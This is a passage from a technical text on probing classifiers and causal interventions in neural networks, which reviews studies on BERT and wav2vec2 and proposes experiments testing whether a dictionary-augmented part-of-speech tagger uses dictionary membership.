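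Transfer between data sets is better evidence, because wording that gives away the answer in one data set rarely helps with another. Garg trained text classifiers on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another and tested them on Spanish–English translations. The classifiers were right 49% of the time and the published probes 97%. After training on statements about cities and their negations, the text classifiers reached 50% on negated translations, while the probes reached 96% and 99%.

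Two other transfers went badly. A probe trained only on "larger than" statements was right about 7% of "smaller than" statements in the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% in the 70-billion one. A probe trained on statements about cities was right about 75% and 37% of their negations in the same two models. The successful probes were trained on both a type of statement and its opposite, which probably kept them from relying on cues that reverse when the statement does. The claim holds for probes trained on both, but a probe trained on a single kind of statement may have learned something else.

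**User attributes.** In *Designing a dashboard for transparency and control of conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes on Llama-2-Chat to predict facts about the user from a conversation. They applied "reading" probes after a prompt that asks the model about the user, and "control" probes at the end of the user's message. The table compares the probes' accuracy, in percent, with that of an n-gram classifier on the conversation.

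| Attribute | Text alone | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98 | 98 | 96 |
| Gender | 92 | 94 | 91 |
| Education | 97 | 96 | 93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 96 | 97 | 95 |

The text accounts for almost all of these scores. Every reading probe lies within the confidence interval of its floor, and every control probe lies below its floor. With so little headroom, the recovered shares are too unstable to be useful. The education control probe, for example, is four points below its floor and has a share of −1.17.

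This result was almost inevitable given the data. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat wrote the conversations to portray users with particular attributes, so the wording reveals those attributes. Some of the cues are specific to the model that wrote the text, since classifiers trained on GPT-3.5's conversations reached only 76% to 90% on Llama-2-Chat's. Llama-2-Chat may still represent its users' attributes internally, but testing this would require conversations whose wording doesn't reveal them.

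### Predicting the vectors from several properties

An ordinary probe predicts a property from vectors. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, do the reverse with an *encoding probe*, a linear regression that predicts the numbers in a vector from several properties of the word at once. They then remove one group of properties, refit the regression, and measure how much more of the variance goes unexplained. If removing parts of speech makes no difference while word identity stays in the regression, parts of speech add nothing to what word identity already explains, even if an ordinary probe can predict them easily.

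In BERT, removing lexical features (fastText embeddings) increased the unexplained variance more than removing syntactic ones, but both mattered. Shen and colleagues conclude that word identity alone does not account for the syntactic information. The result is weaker than it sounds, partly because their syntactic features include word position and sentence length, which are not really grammar. Also, a linear classifier predicted parts of speech from their fastText embeddings with only 63% accuracy, while assigning each word its most frequent tag reached 89.9% in Zhang and Bowman's English data. The embeddings evidently miss much of the information a word gives about its part of speech, and the syntactic features may have supplied some of it.

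Results for wav2vec2, a speech model, show that a property can be easy to predict from a vector and still account for very little of it. An ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy at the best layer and the speech sound with 70.3% (both averaged equally over classes). Yet in the encoding probe, which predicts the vectors from the features, removing phonetic features reduced the variance explained more than removing the speaker's identity did. In a version trained further to recognise speakers, an ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds from the top layers better than the baseline, although phonetic features explained almost none of the variance there.

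Feature groups with more numbers have an advantage in this comparison. When Shen and colleagues compressed the lexical features from 100 numbers to 25, the contribution of those features in wav2vec2 fell to about 57% of its original size. The researchers therefore trust comparisons of the same features across models more.

The tagger study needs that kind of comparison. One could predict the 64 numbers in each tagger's character-based vectors from a word's length, frequency, last few letters, parts of speech and dictionary membership. Suppose these properties together leave 40% of the variance unexplained in both taggers, and removing membership raises this to 40.2% in the base tagger and 42% in DsDs. Membership would then explain more of the variance in the DsDs vectors than in the base tagger's, even with length held constant, which the original probes could not show.

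The encoding probe would need thorough spelling features, however. If they omit an ending that is common among listed words, dictionary membership will appear to explain variance that comes from the ending. Stretching the vectors along some directions also changes the result, as it does with cosine distances, because the probe measures variance. A direction that varies little therefore adds little to the result, even though the next layer may respond strongly to it.

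### Choosing a floor for the tagger

Word identity, the most obvious floor for dictionary membership, predicts membership perfectly. The floor and ceiling are then both 1, so the headroom is zero and the formula for the recovered share divides by zero.

This conclusion is about what the word determines, but a probe has to learn from examples. Plank and Klerke tested their probe on new words, for which a classifier given only an arbitrary number for each word could only guess. Word identity therefore either determines the answer or gives no help, depending on whether "the floor" means what the word determines or what such a classifier can predict for new words.

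A floor based on spelling lies between these extremes. One could train a classifier on the n-grams that Garg used for place names and test it on the same folds as the probe. Information would best be added in stages, starting with length and frequency, then the last three letters, then all n-grams. If the final classifier matched the probe on the DsDs vectors, spelling regularities would be enough to explain that probe's score. This would also test the suggestion by Plank and colleagues that the French dictionary favours certain spellings. If it does, the spelling floor for French should be unusually high. With the random dictionaries proposed earlier, where a coin flip decides whether each word keeps its entry, every spelling floor would fall to chance on new words.

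A spelling floor cannot explain why DsDs scored higher than the base tagger, however, because both compute their vectors from the same spellings.

### What DsDs adds to the base tagger

To study that difference, the floor should be the base tagger's own vector. Let $c_{\text{base}}$ and $c_{\text{DsDs}}$ be the two taggers' character-based vectors for the same word, and let $M$ be its dictionary membership. The quantity of interest is

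$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(c_{\text{DsDs}} \to M \mid c_{\text{base}}) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(M \mid c_{\text{base}}) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(M \mid c_{\text{base}}, c_{\text{DsDs}})$$

One logistic regression receives the base vector followed by 64 zeros, and another receives both vectors, 128 numbers in all. Both use the same folds, which keep all forms of a lemma together. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines the same quantity for any representation and any second variable.

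Invented results for a dictionary that lists 30% of the words show how to read the comparison.

| Vectors the probe receives | Remaining uncertainty, in bits |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| Base tagger | 0.75 |
| DsDs | 0.70 |
| Base tagger and DsDs | 0.66 |
| Two separately trained base taggers | 0.71 |

Adding the DsDs vector to the base vector reduces the uncertainty by 0.09 bits. Comparing the two taggers separately, as Plank and Klerke did, gives only 0.05. The missing 0.04 bits are what the base vector would add to the DsDs vector, that is, what DsDs has lost or made harder to use. This relationship always holds:

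$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(c_{\text{DsDs}} \to M) - I_{\mathcal{V}}(c_{\text{base}} \to M) = I_{\mathcal{V}}(c_{\text{DsDs}} \to M \mid c_{\text{base}}) - I_{\mathcal{V}}(c_{\text{base}} \to M \mid c_{\text{DsDs}})$$

The difference between the two separate scores is therefore a gain minus a loss. In Spanish and Croatian, where DsDs did not score higher, the dictionary may have had no effect on how well the vectors predict membership, or it may have produced a gain that was offset by an equal or larger loss. The published scores cannot distinguish these cases, but the two conditional measurements could.

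The last row of the table is a necessary control, because without it almost any second network would seem to add something. Two base taggers with different random starting weights arrange the same spellings differently, so a logistic regression can usually predict better from both vectors than from one. In the example, a second base tagger adds 0.04 bits, so only the remaining 0.05 of DsDs's 0.09 bits can be due to the dictionary. The researcher should average over many pairs of training runs, because one pair may be unusual.

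Overfitting works in the opposite direction. The zeros give both probes the same number of weights, but weights on zeros have no effect, so only the probe with two real vectors can use the extra 64 weights to fit chance patterns in its training words. With a small vocabulary, this could hide a real gain or even make the estimate negative.

One could compare languages by dividing the gain by the headroom, which is the most that any source could add to the base vector. Spelling fully determines whether a word is in the dictionary, so the headroom is all the uncertainty that remains given the base vector, or 0.75 bits. DsDs would recover 12% of it and a second base tagger 5%. These shares would probably look small even if the dictionary had a strong effect, because no probe can learn from other words which entries volunteers happened to leave out.

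By the data-processing inequality, the DsDs vector cannot contain more information than the input it is computed from. It can improve on that input only for a limited family of probes, here logistic regressions, so a gain means that the vector makes some information easier for them to extract.

Encoding dictionary membership in the character-based vector is also of little use to the rest of the tagger, because the sentence-level LSTM in DsDs already receives the dictionary vector. The character-based vector can still add information about parts of speech, especially for words the dictionary doesn't list.

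For unlisted words that are also absent from the tagger's training text, the more useful test is the one proposed earlier, with parts of speech as the target. In the present notation, $T$ is the part of speech, and the baseline also includes the word embedding $w$, which both taggers share:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(c_{\text{DsDs}} \to T \mid w, c_{\text{base}})$$

If DsDs added more than a second base tagger did, training with the dictionary would have made grammatical information about unfamiliar words easier to extract from their spelling. This comparison would not show whether the tagger uses that information. Testing that requires changing the vectors and observing the tags.

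## Whether the network uses what a probe finds

A probe may detect information that the tagger never uses, because the probe can rely on any direction in the character-based vectors, including those that hardly affect what the sentence-level LSTM computes.

The tagger's output layer shows how this can happen. With 12 tags, it computes 12 weighted sums of the numbers in $v_i$. If $v_i$ has more than 12 numbers, there is always some way to change them that leaves all 12 sums the same. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026), in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, write this as

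$$W h = W h_{\parallel} + W h_{\perp} = W h_{\parallel}$$

where $h_{\perp}$ is the part of a vector $h$ that the weights $W$ cancel out. If $h_{\perp}$ contained a word's exact length, a probe would find it there, although changing it could never change a tag.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines the difference between containing a model and using it. A network *contains* a model of something if a simple function can recover the model from the hidden vectors, and it *uses* the model if its output can be computed from what that function recovers. Probing tests only whether the network contains the model. Testing whether the network uses it usually requires an *intervention*, which means changing an internal vector or an input to see whether the output changes.

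### Properties the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on data in which a grammatical property could not help, then probed for that property. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They used MultiNLI, a standard data set for this task, and selected the 69,652 of its 392,702 training pairs in which the main verb of both sentences is in the past tense. Since tense is the same in every pair, it cannot help distinguish the three answers. They did the same for singular subjects and singular objects. For comparison, they trained other networks on the same number of ordinary pairs.

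The table shows the probe's percentage accuracy on sentence vectors made by averaging the outputs of a bidirectional LSTM. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Ordinary pairs | Pairs with the property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

The probe did almost as well when the property was useless for the network's task. Its training and test data shared none of the verbs and nouns that reveal the answer, so it had not just memorised those words. Much of the information came from the pretrained word embeddings. On the full training set, replacing them with random starting values lowered accuracy on tense from 82.5% to 61.4%. But even with random starting values, the probe did about equally well on networks trained on ordinary pairs (63.8%) and on past-tense pairs (63.1%).

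This design may still have left the networks some use for tense. Only the main verbs had to be in the past tense, so other verbs could vary, and the automatic method for identifying tense agreed with the original probing labels only 89% of the time.

In a second, artificial task, Ravichander and colleagues trained a network to decide whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" into a random half of the strings, where it had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still identify the strings containing a "c" with accuracy well above chance. They also varied the size of the network from 10 to 600 units. Smaller networks did the task equally well but retained less information about the "c".

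The tagger's character-based vectors are fairly small, but they too may contain information that the tagger has no use for, such as word length.

### Removing a property from the vectors

*Amnesic probing* tests whether a network uses a property by removing it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied it to BERT, which predicts words from their context. For parts of speech, the procedure is:

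1. Train a linear classifier to predict parts of speech from BERT's vectors.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left and remove its directions too. Continue until a classifier does no better than always guessing the most common tag.
4. Pass the edited vectors to BERT's output layer and measure how many words it still predicts correctly.
5. Repeat the measurement after removing equally many random directions.

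Steps 1 to 3 are called *iterative nullspace projection*, or INLP. To remove a single direction $w$ from a vector $h$, one computes

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

Suppose a classifier has learned the weights $w$ = (1, 2) and a word has the vector $h$ = (4, 3). Then $h \cdot w$ is 4 + 6 = 10 and $\|w\|^2$ is 1 + 4 = 5, so the edit subtracts 10/5 = 2 times $w$ from $h$, giving (4, 3) − 2 × (1, 2) = (2, −1). The classifier's weighted sum is now 2 − 2 = 0. The edit makes this sum 0 for every word, so the classifier can no longer tell words apart.

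In the main experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy started at 94%. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
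| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing the directions that distinguish the 12 parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 percentage points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by about 4. The drop varied widely between parts of speech. In a version that hid the word from BERT, accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. BERT often replaced function words with content words, for example "and" with "rotate".

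Phrase boundaries gave the opposite result. A probe could find them easily, but removing them did no harm. This is good evidence that a network can encode a property without using it, at least at that layer. Elazar and colleagues suspect that BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they removed the boundaries from those layers, with the word hidden, removal from the middle layers did the most harm.

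Elazar and colleagues also conclude that probe accuracy is a poor guide to importance in general, because across the six properties it hardly correlated with the effect of removing the property (a rank correlation of about 0.09 in size, p = 0.87). This evidence is weaker, because with six properties only a rank correlation of about 0.89 or more would be statistically significant. The effects are also hard to compare, because removing 738 directions from vectors of 768 numbers does great damage whatever those directions encode. If importance is measured by how much further accuracy falls than when random directions are removed, the figures in the table give a rank correlation of about 0.6, which is also far from significant.

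To check further, Elazar and colleagues gave the removed labels back to BERT as an extra input and retrained its output layer. With the 12 parts of speech restored, accuracy rose to 97.3%, about the same as when BERT receives the extra labels and nothing has been removed. With grammatical relations restored, accuracy reached only 73.8%, so removing them had evidently destroyed other information as well.

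### Removing too much or too little

A classifier trained to find one property may also rely on other properties that tend to occur with it. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that this can happen even when the first property alone would be enough for perfect accuracy.

Suppose each word's vector has two numbers. The first is positive for verbs and negative for nouns, the second is positive for words listed in the dictionary and negative for unlisted ones, and the tagger uses only the first. A probe that perfectly detects whether a word is listed would have the weights (0, 1). Removing that direction would change a listed verb's vector from (1, 3) to (1, 0), but the tagger would still label it a verb because the first number is unchanged.

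But if most listed words are verbs, the probe may learn the weights (1, 2) instead. The same verb then becomes

$$(1, 3) - \frac{7}{5}\,(1, 2) = (-0.4,\; 0.2)$$

The first number is now negative, so the tagger labels the word a noun. An unlisted verb with the vector (1, −3) becomes (2, −1) and is still labelled a verb. The tagger now makes mistakes that depend on dictionary membership, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that it had been using membership before the change.

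Kumar and colleagues observed this in practice. They trained classifiers on data in which a certain property never varied, so the classifiers could not have learned to use it. They then applied INLP to remove the property, which should have had no effect. In one test, the task was to recognise contradictions and the property was the presence of negation words such as "never". Whenever contradictions and negation words were correlated in the data used for removal, accuracy eventually fell to the level of guessing. On two sets of Twitter messages, it fell below 60%.

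Comparing with random directions doesn't solve this problem. The probe's direction is partly aligned with the feature the tagger uses, and a random direction usually isn't, so intervening on the probe's direction will harm tagging more even if the tagger never uses membership.

Removal can also be incomplete, because INLP removes only what a linear classifier can find. Later layers may be able to reconstruct the property from what remains. When Elazar and colleagues removed parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than before.

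### How reliable are the interventions?

More careful methods change the size of the effects considerably. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats three of the BERT experiments with two alternatives to INLP. *Mean projection* removes one direction per class, from the average vector of all other classes to the average vector of that class. *LEACE* removes everything a linear classifier could use while changing the vectors as little as possible. The table gives word-prediction accuracy (%) after removal, with the result for removing equally many random directions in brackets. Accuracy before removal was 94.1%.

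| Property removed | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the chosen ones in two of the three cases, so those results are no evidence that BERT uses the property. The newer methods needed to remove only 12 to 45 directions, and removing that many at random did almost no damage. The conclusion that BERT uses parts of speech is therefore still supported, but removing the 12 tags now causes a drop of 4 to 7 points instead of 32. Because the results differ this much, a figure from one removal method is a poor estimate of how much a network depends on a property.

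It may be better to switch a property than to remove it. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) edited BERT's vectors for sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door", where BERT must choose between "lock" and "locks". They aimed to change the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", without affecting that of "keys", and used separately trained probes to check both. The table gives the scores for BERT's last layer. A score of 1 is perfect, and the final column is the harmonic mean of the other two.

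| Method | Subject changed as intended | Other noun unaffected | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (removes the property) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE (removes the property) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep (switches it, linear) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM (switches it, nonlinear) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but moves the vector to the opposite side of their boundary, for example from singular to plural. Canby and colleagues think removal scores worse because it produces vectors with no natural counterpart. The subject of an English sentence is always singular or plural. The checking probes were not trained on vectors with number removed, so part of the low score may come from probe error. No method was the most reliable in every layer, and the study did not include mean projection or LEACE.

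The network may also respond unpredictably to a vector unlike any it normally computes. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all natural vectors lie within a circle of radius 1. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. They found that three common intervention methods produced vectors that differed from natural ones by more than natural ones differ among themselves. This is harmless if the difference does not affect later layers. But an edit can set off computations that never occur with real input, and these may happen to produce the output the researcher expected.

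One response is to restrict where removal is used. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, applies it only to a disease-detection task, because a patient can lack a symptom, whereas nobody in its other data sets lacks an occupation or a gender. Another is to keep the edited vectors close to natural ones. *MANCE* (Avitan and Goldberg, 2026) estimates the region that natural vectors occupy and confines each removal step to it. In 119 test settings with text and images, its best version achieved the strongest results so far for removing information that nonlinear classifiers can find.

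The choice of probe matters too. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compares linear regression probes with and without a penalty on large weights. Probes without a penalty predicted the target property, but changing the network's vectors along their directions did not have the expected effect on its output. Changes along the directions of probes with a penalty largely did, provided the researchers chose the penalty's strength by testing interventions instead of prediction accuracy. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks a model's vectors into many features and finds that a number of the features a probe relies on most have little influence on the model's behaviour.

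If removing one direction has no effect, the network may still use the information a probe finds, because it may rely on several directions. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) recommends removing a larger set of directions next. In one of the two models it describes, removing a single direction was enough to produce a specific effect. In the other, even removing 16 directions had no specific effect, although a probe could read the information easily.

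Recent reviews treat interventions as stronger evidence than probing about what a network does. In *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Kendiukhov (2025) describes probing as correlational and considers *activation patching* a more rigorous test. Activation patching copies internal vectors from one input's computation into another's. *Understanding AI from the Inside* states that probing can show that information is present, or suggest hypotheses worth testing, but cannot support a claim that the network uses the information. It adds that an intervention without effect does not prove that the information is unused, because the network may have the same information elsewhere.

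By this standard, Plank and Klerke's results show that the character-based vectors changed, and leave open whether the change affects any tags.

### Three interventions on the tagger

The tagger is easier to test than BERT in one respect, because the dictionary is a separate input that a researcher can edit directly. The three experiments proposed below all use taggers that are already trained, but differ in which vectors they change.

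| Intervention | What changes | What stays the same | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap or blank a word's own entry | The word's dictionary vector | All character-based vectors | Direct use of the entry |
| Blank the neighbours' entries | The neighbours' dictionary vectors | All three input vectors of the word itself | The forward route through the sentence |
| Erase the membership direction | The character-based vectors | Dictionary vectors and word embeddings | Use of what the probe found |

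One test is to replace the dictionary entry for *allenavo* with a noun's entry, or remove it, and see whether DsDs still tags the word as a verb. If the tag changes with the entry, the tagger uses the dictionary as an input. This would not be evidence about the hidden layers that Plank and Klerke were interested in, because the character-based vectors stay the same. If the tag doesn't change, the tagger may not use the entry, or the spelling and context may be enough on their own. Testing ambiguous and unfamiliar words separately would help to distinguish these cases.

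Kumar and colleagues did something similar in an artificial task. A classifier had to detect number words, and sentence length was the irrelevant property. They varied the length of the input sentences and measured how much the classifier's predicted probability changed. Editing the input directly means that no probe is needed to locate the property.

Blanking an entry produces a vector of zeros, which is common in DsDs's training, so the objection to unnatural vectors is weaker here than for BERT. It still applies to some extent because a very common word without an entry would be an unusual combination. A missing entry can also be a clue to the tag, so if most unlisted words in the training text are names, blanking a verb's entry may push the tagger towards NOUN.

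The same experiment could help show whether the dictionary weakens what the tagger learns from spelling. Suppose the base tagger gets 90% of listed words right, while DsDs gets 92% right with their entries but only 87% without them. DsDs would then have come to depend on the entries, and there would be three possible reasons why it does worse than the base tagger without them. Either its character-based vectors contain less grammatical information than the base tagger's, or its sentence-level LSTM makes less use of those vectors, or the missing entries mislead it. A part-of-speech probe on both taggers' character-based vectors could test the first explanation. The taggers with random dictionaries proposed earlier would help test the third, because their words lost entries at random, which makes a missing entry a less informative clue.

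One test would blank the dictionary entries of the words around a word that is in neither the dictionary nor the training text. In "every blicket", for example, "every" would lose its entry, while "blicket" would keep all its own input vectors. Any change in the tag of "blicket" must therefore come through the sentence-level LSTM.

Suppose the base tagger gets 70.0% of such words right in some language and DsDs gets 72.0%, but DsDs falls to 70.4% when the neighbours' entries are blank. Most of the gain would then depend on those entries, and better character-based vectors could explain little of it. If DsDs stayed at 72.0%, the gain would have to come from something that training changed, such as the character-based vectors or the sentence-level LSTM, whose weights also differ between the taggers.

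A fall in accuracy could also mean that the unusual input has disrupted the tagger. In a language with a large dictionary, few training sentences consist entirely of unlisted words. Blanking one neighbour at a time would keep the input closer to the training data. One could also check the tagger's accuracy on punctuation marks, whose tags hardly depend on context. If it starts to mislabel those, the input is too unusual for the test to be informative.

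**The membership direction.** The third experiment is amnesic probing applied to the character-based vectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* credits Giulianelli and colleagues with first showing, in 2018, that a trained probe can be used to change a network's behaviour, and Elazar and colleagues note that their network was an LSTM. For the tagger, one would do the following:

1. Compute the average character-based vector of listed words and of unlisted words in the tagger's training text. The difference between the two averages is the membership direction.
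2. Remove this direction from the character-based vectors of other words, and check that a newly trained membership probe now fails.
3. Let the tagger finish its computation with the edited vectors, and measure how many tags it still gets right.
4. Repeat this with 1,000 random directions.
5. Do all of this for the base tagger too.

Mean projection suits the tagger better than INLP because the tagger's vectors have only 64 dimensions. In BERT, INLP needed 22 rounds, each removing 12 directions, to remove information about the 12 parts of speech. Five such rounds would remove 60 of the tagger's dimensions.

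The random directions used for comparison should account for about as much of a vector's squared length as the membership direction does. On average, a random direction accounts for 1/64 of it, or 1.6%. If the membership direction accounts for 5%, removing it is a larger change and may do more damage for that reason alone.

If removing the membership direction does no more damage than removing these, there is no evidence that the tagger uses it. That would be unsurprising for DsDs, which also has the dictionary vector. The dictionary could still have improved the character-based vectors in other directions.

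If removal does the same extra damage in both taggers, the direction probably contains ordinary spelling information, such as common verb endings, that the base tagger learned without a dictionary. More damage in DsDs would mean that DsDs depends more on whatever distinguishes listed from unlisted words in these vectors. This could still be grammar rather than dictionary membership, as in the example where the probe's direction leaned towards verbs. If a part-of-speech probe works less well after removal, the removed direction contained grammatical information too.

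A useful second test would be to switch the property instead of removing it, since switching was much more reliable in BERT. The test would move the vector of an unlisted word towards the average of listed words and check whether the word's tag changes.

However, parts of speech are again a better target than dictionary membership for testing whether the dictionary helps with unfamiliar words. Mean projection would take out at most 12 directions to remove part-of-speech information. If this reduced accuracy more for DsDs than for the base tagger on words in neither the dictionary nor the training text, DsDs would depend more on grammatical information in its character-based vectors. If DsDs was also more accurate on those words before the removal, and remained so when the neighbouring words' dictionary entries were blanked, the results together would be good evidence that training with the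 dictionary had improved the spelling component in a way the tagger uses.
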